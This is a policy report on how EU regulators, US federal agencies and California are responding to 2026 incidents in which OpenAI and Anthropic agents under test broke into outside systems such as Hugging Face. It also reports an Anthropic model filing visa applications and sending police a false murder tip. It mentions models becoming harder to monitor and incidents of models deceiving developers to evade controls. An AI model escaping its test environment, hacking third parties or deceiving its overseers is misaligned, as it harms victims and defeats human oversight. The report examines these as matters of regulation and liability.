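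The European Commission's procedural rules let it order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It may do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. As of early December, the Commission had not opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, but nothing suggests that it was considering such an order.

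A provider could go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission adopted the procedural rules under Articles 92 and 101, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so it is unclear how the Commission would punish a company that ignored one.

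Companies have more protection against corrective measures than against requests for information. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives model providers the rights that manufacturers have under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company without delay and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

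The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce a risk at EU level, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. If a company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

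A settlement of this kind would give the Commission binding promises on matters such as sandbox security, monitoring and contractor supervision, and the companies would avoid a finding against them. But the Commission would not have to decide whether the Act covers testing, so another provider could raise the same defence after the next break-in.

### Fines: Article 101

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out when the Commission can fine a provider. The provider must have done one of the following, either intentionally or negligently:

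- broken the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or given an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93.

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack real targets, but the Commission would have to show only that the companies had been negligent, for example in how they secured their test environments or responded to alerts.

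The Commission can use its other powers before it opens proceedings. After opening them, it must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. Under the procedural rules, the company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives the findings, and even then only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may generally see the unredacted documents. If the Commission decides there are no grounds for a fine, it must formally close the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

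Article 101 does not provide for a structured dialogue of its own. However, when the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider binding commitments and Code of Practice commitments, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

ZDF expects the procedure to take months or even years, and experience with the Digital Services Act supports this. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

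The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and each request for information restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten. It therefore has until at least October 2031 to fine a company for conduct covered by its October 2026 requests. The time limit does not determine whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct that took place before its enforcement powers began.

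### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. ZDF mentions only the percentage, which is the limit that applies to OpenAI. Christoph notes that the equivalent maximum is 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the EU's data protection law.

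ZDF puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at just under EUR 400 million, based on figures for 2025. At 3% of turnover, that implies a turnover of slightly less than EUR 13.3 billion. The figure will probably be out of date by the time the Commission decides, because the "preceding financial year" is presumably the year before the decision. A fine in 2027 would then depend on turnover in 2026. Every additional EUR 1 billion of turnover would raise the maximum by EUR 30 million.

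Other accounts give different percentages. The Reuters text in Dunya News refers to fines of up to 7%, and Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or EUR 7.5 million for companies that do not comply with information requests or that deny access to a model. Neither figure appears in Article 101. Both probably come from Article 99, which sets fines for other parts of the Act, including 7% for prohibited uses of AI and 1% for misleading national authorities. The difference is large for a company of OpenAI's size:

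| Rate | Who gives it | Maximum on a turnover of EUR 13.3 billion | In Article 101? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | ZDFheute, for ignoring risks or giving too little information | About EUR 400 million | Yes |
| 7% | Dunya News, for fines that could follow the requests | About EUR 930 million | No |
| 1% | Christoph, for failures to provide information or access | About EUR 133 million | No |

The maximum fine for a late or misleading reply is therefore the same as for breaching a duty such as risk assessment. A late reply would normally bring a much smaller fine, because the Commission has to consider how serious the failure was and how long it lasted. A deliberately misleading answer about an escaped agent could bring a larger one.

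The Commission could fine OpenAI or Anthropic for a misleading answer about its tests without first showing that the tests themselves broke the Act. This gives the AI Office some leverage over both companies even while it is unclear whether the Act covers testing. Both companies answered its questions after the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, so they could not object that the request came too early. A company's best defence would probably be that the Commission can request information only to assess compliance with the Act, and so had no right to ask about activities that the Act does not cover.

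## The critics' view that enforcement will be slow, weak and incomplete

Most critics accept that the Commission has the powers it describes, but they doubt that the AI Office has enough skilled people to use them. They also suspect that the EU will be lenient with American companies because it fears the US government's reaction. They expect cases to take years, and even a large fine would not compensate the victims of a break-in.

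### Staff and technical expertise

Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, thinks the department in charge needs far more people and technical knowledge, ZDFheute reports. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in a written answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in late July.

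The 38 additional people announced on 31 July would nearly double the safety unit if they all joined it. But in late September the New York Times still counted about 40 people there, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The European Commission (2026) was accepting applications for contract posts at the AI Office until 8 September, five weeks after its enforcement powers began. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total, which may not tempt engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

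Some of the extra staff will be needed for new tasks. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI under supervision. It is unclear whether the 53 include the 38 posts. The draft of the Digital Omnibus that Christoph described in May made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms. People hired for those tasks would not necessarily help with a case about escaped agents.

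Five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May that the office's resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites an April Politico report that some of the office's own officials considered it understaffed and too low in the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In her answer to Müller, Virkkunen said the whole AI Office employed "more than 140".

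Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. The institute has a narrower job, since it tests models and does research but cannot fine anyone, so the comparison is better evidence of competition for experts than of how many people a regulator needs. Christoph writes that, within the Commission, the team that enforces the Digital Services Act is larger than the AI Office's and learned from years of competition cases.

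The Commission replies that the AI Office has help from others. ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff, and the AI Office can call on the Scientific Panel and appoint outside experts. This reply is reasonable for the questions sent so far, since a few well-informed people can write a good request for information. Checking the answers is harder. For example, the AI Office would need Anthropic's records and a good deal of technical help to repeat the company's search through its own test runs.

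The outside review at OpenAI suggests that access may matter even more than numbers. Three researchers could establish how many agents had taken part because OpenAI gave them access. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the means to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties otherwise depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

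### Dependence on the United States

An unnamed EU official told AFP that the EU's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the Act, ZDF reports. ZDF gives no example of a decision that Brussels softened or delayed. The remark shows that at least one EU official shares the critics' worry, but it is weak evidence that this dependence has affected the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

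The EU's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos models is better documented. According to LaCasse, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told MEPs on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet produced access. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with MEPs and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission one of its own new models. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access in person.

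ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The American export stop can explain only part of the delay. It lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The Commission had been asking for access for weeks before the stop began, and ENISA was still waiting two months after it ended. Anthropic's choices about whom to give access probably account for much of the rest of the delay.

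In May the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the AI Office would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the office's powers took effect. Those powers would be of limited use if the US government banned the model's export, because the provider would then have to break either American or European law. A company that had obeyed its own government's order would have a decent defence against a fine. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that MEPs questioned Anthropic on 14 July about American control over access to advanced models. The problem extends beyond one company because Europe has no equivalent models of its own.

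Washington has also used trade threats. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what the office called discrimination against American ones. In July 2026, McNeil reported that EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irked President Donald Trump. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the Commission in October to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump. The Commission says it is cutting back its digital rules to make Europe more competitive, but outsiders will find it hard to separate that motive from a wish to please Trump.

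The Commission has not looked very timid since the summer. McNeil reported that it had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before the AI Office's powers began. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in October that MLex had named three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as recipients of the AI Office's requests (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance.

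The Commission risks little by requesting information, though. A fine, or an order to take ChatGPT or Claude off the European market, would be a much better test of its independence, and European businesses that rely on those products would object too. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical consequences of doing so alone. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may ease the pressure somewhat. The Financial Times reported, in Uuk's summary, that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement more likely.

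### How long a case could take

Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. The procedure is slow by design: the company has a right to reply before any fine, and a court case may follow. The Commission's lawyers therefore have good reason to be thorough, especially as no court has ruled on whether the Act covers tests.

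Answers also lead to further questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises. The difficulty of monitoring is relevant to whether the companies could have caught their agents sooner, but asking about it makes the inquiry larger.

The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act is a useful comparison, because the same institution ran it under a new law with a similar sequence of steps. The Commission's announcements give the dates:

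| Step | X, Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 for the general questions; after 9 October for the break-ins |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | Expected in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None yet |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 | None yet |

The Commission took almost 26 months to get from its first request to the €120 million fine. At that pace, a fine over the break-ins would come around December 2028, when the models involved will probably be obsolete. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by 10 September ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra.

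In 2023 the Commission asked X mainly about illegal content and disinformation. The fine it imposed 26 months later was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, and its investigation into illegal content was still open. A case about escaped agents could split in the same way, with an early decision on something easy to prove, such as a late incident report, and a much later one on risk assessment.

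The AI Office has so far moved at about the same speed as the Digital Services Act team, which opened formal proceedings against X nine and a half weeks after its first request. Eight weeks after the Scientific Panel's meeting on 9 October, Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic were close. The later stages could be quicker than they were for X, because both companies have already published long accounts of what happened. They could also be slower, because the AI Office is smaller and less experienced and the legal arguments about testing are new.

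A slow case can still change behaviour early. Christoph writes that online platforms that might have treated the Digital Services Act as a formality adjusted once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, though he doesn't measure how much they changed. AI companies may already be adjusting in a similar way, but it would be hard to distinguish a response to the Commission from the security work that OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to do anyway after July.

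Several groups want the Commission to act sooner. In July, think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise, The Next Web reported. The signatories of November's open letter want the AI Office to follow up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Interim measures and binding commitments from a company would both be faster than a fine. But the Commission prefers to start with dialogue, which suits a cooperative company better than one that is trying to delay.

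### The liability gap

Fines go into public funds, so even the largest fine the Commission could impose on OpenAI would give nothing to Hugging Face, which had to find the intruder and clean up its servers. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, says that the Act punishes infringements but does not set up a general system of compensation. Victims have to rely mostly on national law, which usually requires them to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the damage.

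The AI Liability Directive would have made that easier. The Commission's 2022 proposal, described on the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

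Jozef Síkela, the Commissioner for International Partnerships, defended the withdrawal of the AI liability directive in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but there was "big reluctance" among national governments and no agreement in sight. Parliament was also divided. In May 2025 its internal market committee had voted 32 to 15 to reject the text as premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive* reported that the two had asked the Commission to update the directive instead of dropping it.

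Síkela pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive as a law that already covers part of the problem. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove fault. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss of private data. Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude broke into could not claim. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which would be a promising defence for OpenAI in the case of its prototype.

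Professor Andrea Bertolini was similarly critical in a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. He found that existing law, including the revised directive, provides neither clear accountability nor adequate compensation for harm from AI, according to the CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. He thought the withdrawn directive would also have been inadequate, and recommended strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for high-risk systems (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). His proposal would not automatically cover the summer's cases, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems.

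Pandit told reporters that when an AI agent hacks someone, it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable, and that more incidents will make the problem worse. Liability was clearer than usual in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had both built and run the agents, and it publicly acknowledged that they carried out the attack. It is less clear in Anthropic's cases because the test environment belonged to a contractor, Irregular. The hardest cases will probably come from ordinary use, when a customer gives a commercial agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into someone else's system to complete it, because the developer could blame the customer's instructions and the customer could blame the model.

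Benifei, Voss, Van Sparrentak and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara have called for an AI liability law in a written question to the Commission, so that people and European companies are not left "empty-handed", ZDF reports. Van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products, according to Stanciuc. That would close the gap the revised Product Liability Directive leaves for prototypes. Politico reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

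Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Her side worries that new liabilities would hold back European developers who are already behind. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office, argues in *Europe struggles to address AI liability* that clear rules would instead encourage businesses to adopt AI by turning an uncertain risk into one that insurers can price. Voss and Kokalari belong to the same political group, so a new proposal would have to overcome opposition from within the centre-right as well as from the national governments that resisted the last one.

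## The US federal response

President Donald Trump's administration prefers voluntary agreements with AI companies to a licensing law. It argues that the companies cooperate willingly and that the United States could lose its lead in AI if it regulates heavily. But federal agencies also used compulsory powers in 2026. In June, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The FTC's demands are the closest American counterpart to the AI Office's requests.

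| Date in 2026 | Federal step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on early government access to models | Voluntary for companies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models | Binding until 1 July |
| 10 August | House Democrats send questions to Anthropic and OpenAI | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | None, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |
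| 9 October | A White House task force tells companies to report incidents | Unclear, with no stated penalty |
| 14 October | The FTC sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compulsory, but only a court can enforce them |

### The argument for voluntary commitments

The White House explained its policy in a fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It contrasted its approach with the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years and said government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". In its view, private companies lead the field, and the country is safest if they can deploy the best models quickly, because those models also help defenders find and fix weaknesses in software.

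The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order's text they come before release to the trusted partners, so officials could see a model earlier than JURIST describes.

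Trump had planned to sign a stronger version in May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry, according to Lawfare. Opponents of the draft said it would slow American developers in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licence requirement. The version he signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30. It also states that nothing in the section on early access authorises mandatory licensing.

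CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most of the large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and concludes that the order may change little in practice. But the agreements are also decent evidence for the administration's view, since the government obtained early access to models without a law, while the EU was still asking Anthropic for access.

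The weakness of a voluntary regime is that a company can stop cooperating. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a safety regime exists to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", which a voluntary one cannot do. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that the order still allows companies to release powerful models.

The summer's break-ins exposed a different gap. The order covers models that a developer plans to release, and its review measures how well they can hack. OpenAI would have had no reason to submit the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and even a compulsory version of the review would probably have missed it.

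### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Export law lets the department require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to sensitive technology. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) says the directive was aimed at foreign use, but Anthropic withdrew the models altogether. It probably had little choice, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and an AI company cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

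The government was concerned about what malicious users could do with the models. It did not know at that point that Claude had already broken into real companies during tests, because Anthropic only discovered this in July. In late June, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Limiting customers could not prevent the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, because it came from OpenAI's own tests.

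In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner has worked on technology policy, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". A writer at a right-leaning think tank takes a similar view, having argued when Trump signed the order that it would lead to compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, the writer took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

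This description is largely right about the companies' position. A developer that has seen the government force a rival's products off the market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. The order's promise of no licensing gives the developer little protection, because it limits only what the early-access section authorises, and the Commerce Department's export powers come from other laws.

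A normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. When Conner wrote, the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models were covered or whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Hendrix called for a more stable system of regulation in June, but none emerged in the following months.

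### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, as the list of incidents grew, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

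Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text refers to possible future "laws or regulations", so the administration has left itself the option of stricter measures.

The federal government took a firmer line within two weeks. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the others in August. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody had hacked the State Department, and it had processed none of the applications. But Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, more than a week before it told the government.

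The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded on 9 October with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. This was "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent, and its statement cited no law that requires companies to report, only the agreement they had signed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

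The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). If it works, the system would give the US government something like the incident reports that the AI Office receives, though it so far has no legal definition of an incident and no fine for hiding one.

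### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has the legal powers that the task force lacks, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four heads. On 30 September, the day after the accord, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began during the summer, according to CBS News reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

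On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which most reports call subpoenas and which work in much the same way. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the agency can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have relevant information. It must describe the conduct it is investigating and the law that conduct may have broken, but it does not have to show a violation. For general studies, the FTC can issue orders that need not relate to a specific law-enforcement case, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. It used such orders to question makers of companion chatbots. By choosing investigative demands instead, the FTC signalled that it was considering enforcement.

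According to one unnamed person cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and records of the companies' privacy policies. The same person said the FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

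#### Deceptive and unfair practices

The request for marketing materials is a clue to the FTC's thinking. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices and deceptive ones, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC could therefore compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, the FTC will want to see those warnings.

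A deception case would have a large advantage over a case under the AI Act, because the FTC would not have to prove that the model that caused the damage was on the market. Even if that model was a prototype, the FTC could rely on claims made to ChatGPT or Claude users. The accord might also matter, because the FTC has often treated broken public promises as deception. The FTC would still have to show that the promises were specific enough to mislead customers.

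Unfairness would be harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The victims of the break-ins were mostly organisations such as Hugging Face. They had no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic ran their tests, so they could hardly have avoided the harm, but the FTC would need to explain why it counts as an injury to consumers.

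OpenAI has faced a similar inquiry before. In 2023 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand for all its advertising about what its products could do and any research on how well consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. That demand does not appear to have led to a public case, so the new ones may not either.

#### How a company can contest a demand

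A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff, who often agree to narrow it or allow more time. It can then petition the FTC's commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. It might argue that the demand is too broad, too costly to answer or outside the agency's authority. Such petitions rarely succeed because the commissioners are judging their own agency's demand. The petitions also usually become public. OpenAI and Anthropic may well prefer to negotiate in private.

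Unlike the Commission under the AI Act, the FTC cannot fine a company for refusing to answer. It has to ask a federal court for an order, and a company that disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt. Judges generally enforce a demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the questions are reasonably relevant and answering them is not too burdensome, without deciding at that stage whether the company broke the law. Lying in response to a demand can be a crime.

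#### What could follow

The FTC may close the investigation, negotiate a settlement or bring a case before its own administrative judge or a federal court. FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as Bot Mutiny notes, citing ABC News, but the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It normally has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, was for violating a 2012 order. A likely outcome for OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore a settlement with years of outside audits, which might affect their testing more than a fine would.

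*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC also planned to question METR, the nonprofit that helped review OpenAI's July incident. METR is probably more useful to the agency as a witness than as a suspect, because its researchers have seen records that neither regulators nor the public have seen. But companies might become more cautious about giving evaluators access if the FTC can obtain what the evaluators see.

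In early December the demands of 14 October were still the FTC's latest publicly known step. Neither company's answers had become public.

### Congress and criminal law

House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about rogue agents on 10 August and asked for replies by 24 August (Nair, 2026, *House Democrats Press Anthropic, OpenAI on Rogue Agents*). Nair notes that the Democrats had no federal framework for such incidents and no earlier enforcement case to build on. The companies had no legal duty to reply because the Democrats, as the minority party, did not control the committees that can issue subpoenas. If November's midterm victory gives them those committees in January 2027, they could repeat the questions under subpoena.

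Criminal law already covers hacking, and in the June order Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access without permission, so it suits cases where a person sends an agent to steal data but is a poor fit for break-ins that neither company intended. Prosecutors might look at what staff did after the early alerts, particularly OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, but even that looks more like carelessness than intent.

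Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement in July, and the Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to cooperate fully with federal and state investigators. Neither fact proves that federal prosecutors have opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI or Anthropic.

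## US state laws and lawsuits, and how the EU step compares

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California law applies to much of what they do. The state's law on the most capable AI models was already in force when the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems, but officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A nonprofit and California's attorney general have since sued OpenAI over the attack, relying mainly on broader laws against hacking, unfair business practices and public nuisances.

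### What SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The law places the heaviest duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which should include OpenAI and Anthropic. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly summarises these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

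Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count if this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

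A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The report goes to the state, not the public. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The maximum penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. It is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state attorney general enforces it.

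SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The rule, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This could have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the developer writes the assessment itself, and a model can do a great deal of harm without coming near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

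### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Cal OES later added that SB 53 was not meant to require a report on every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

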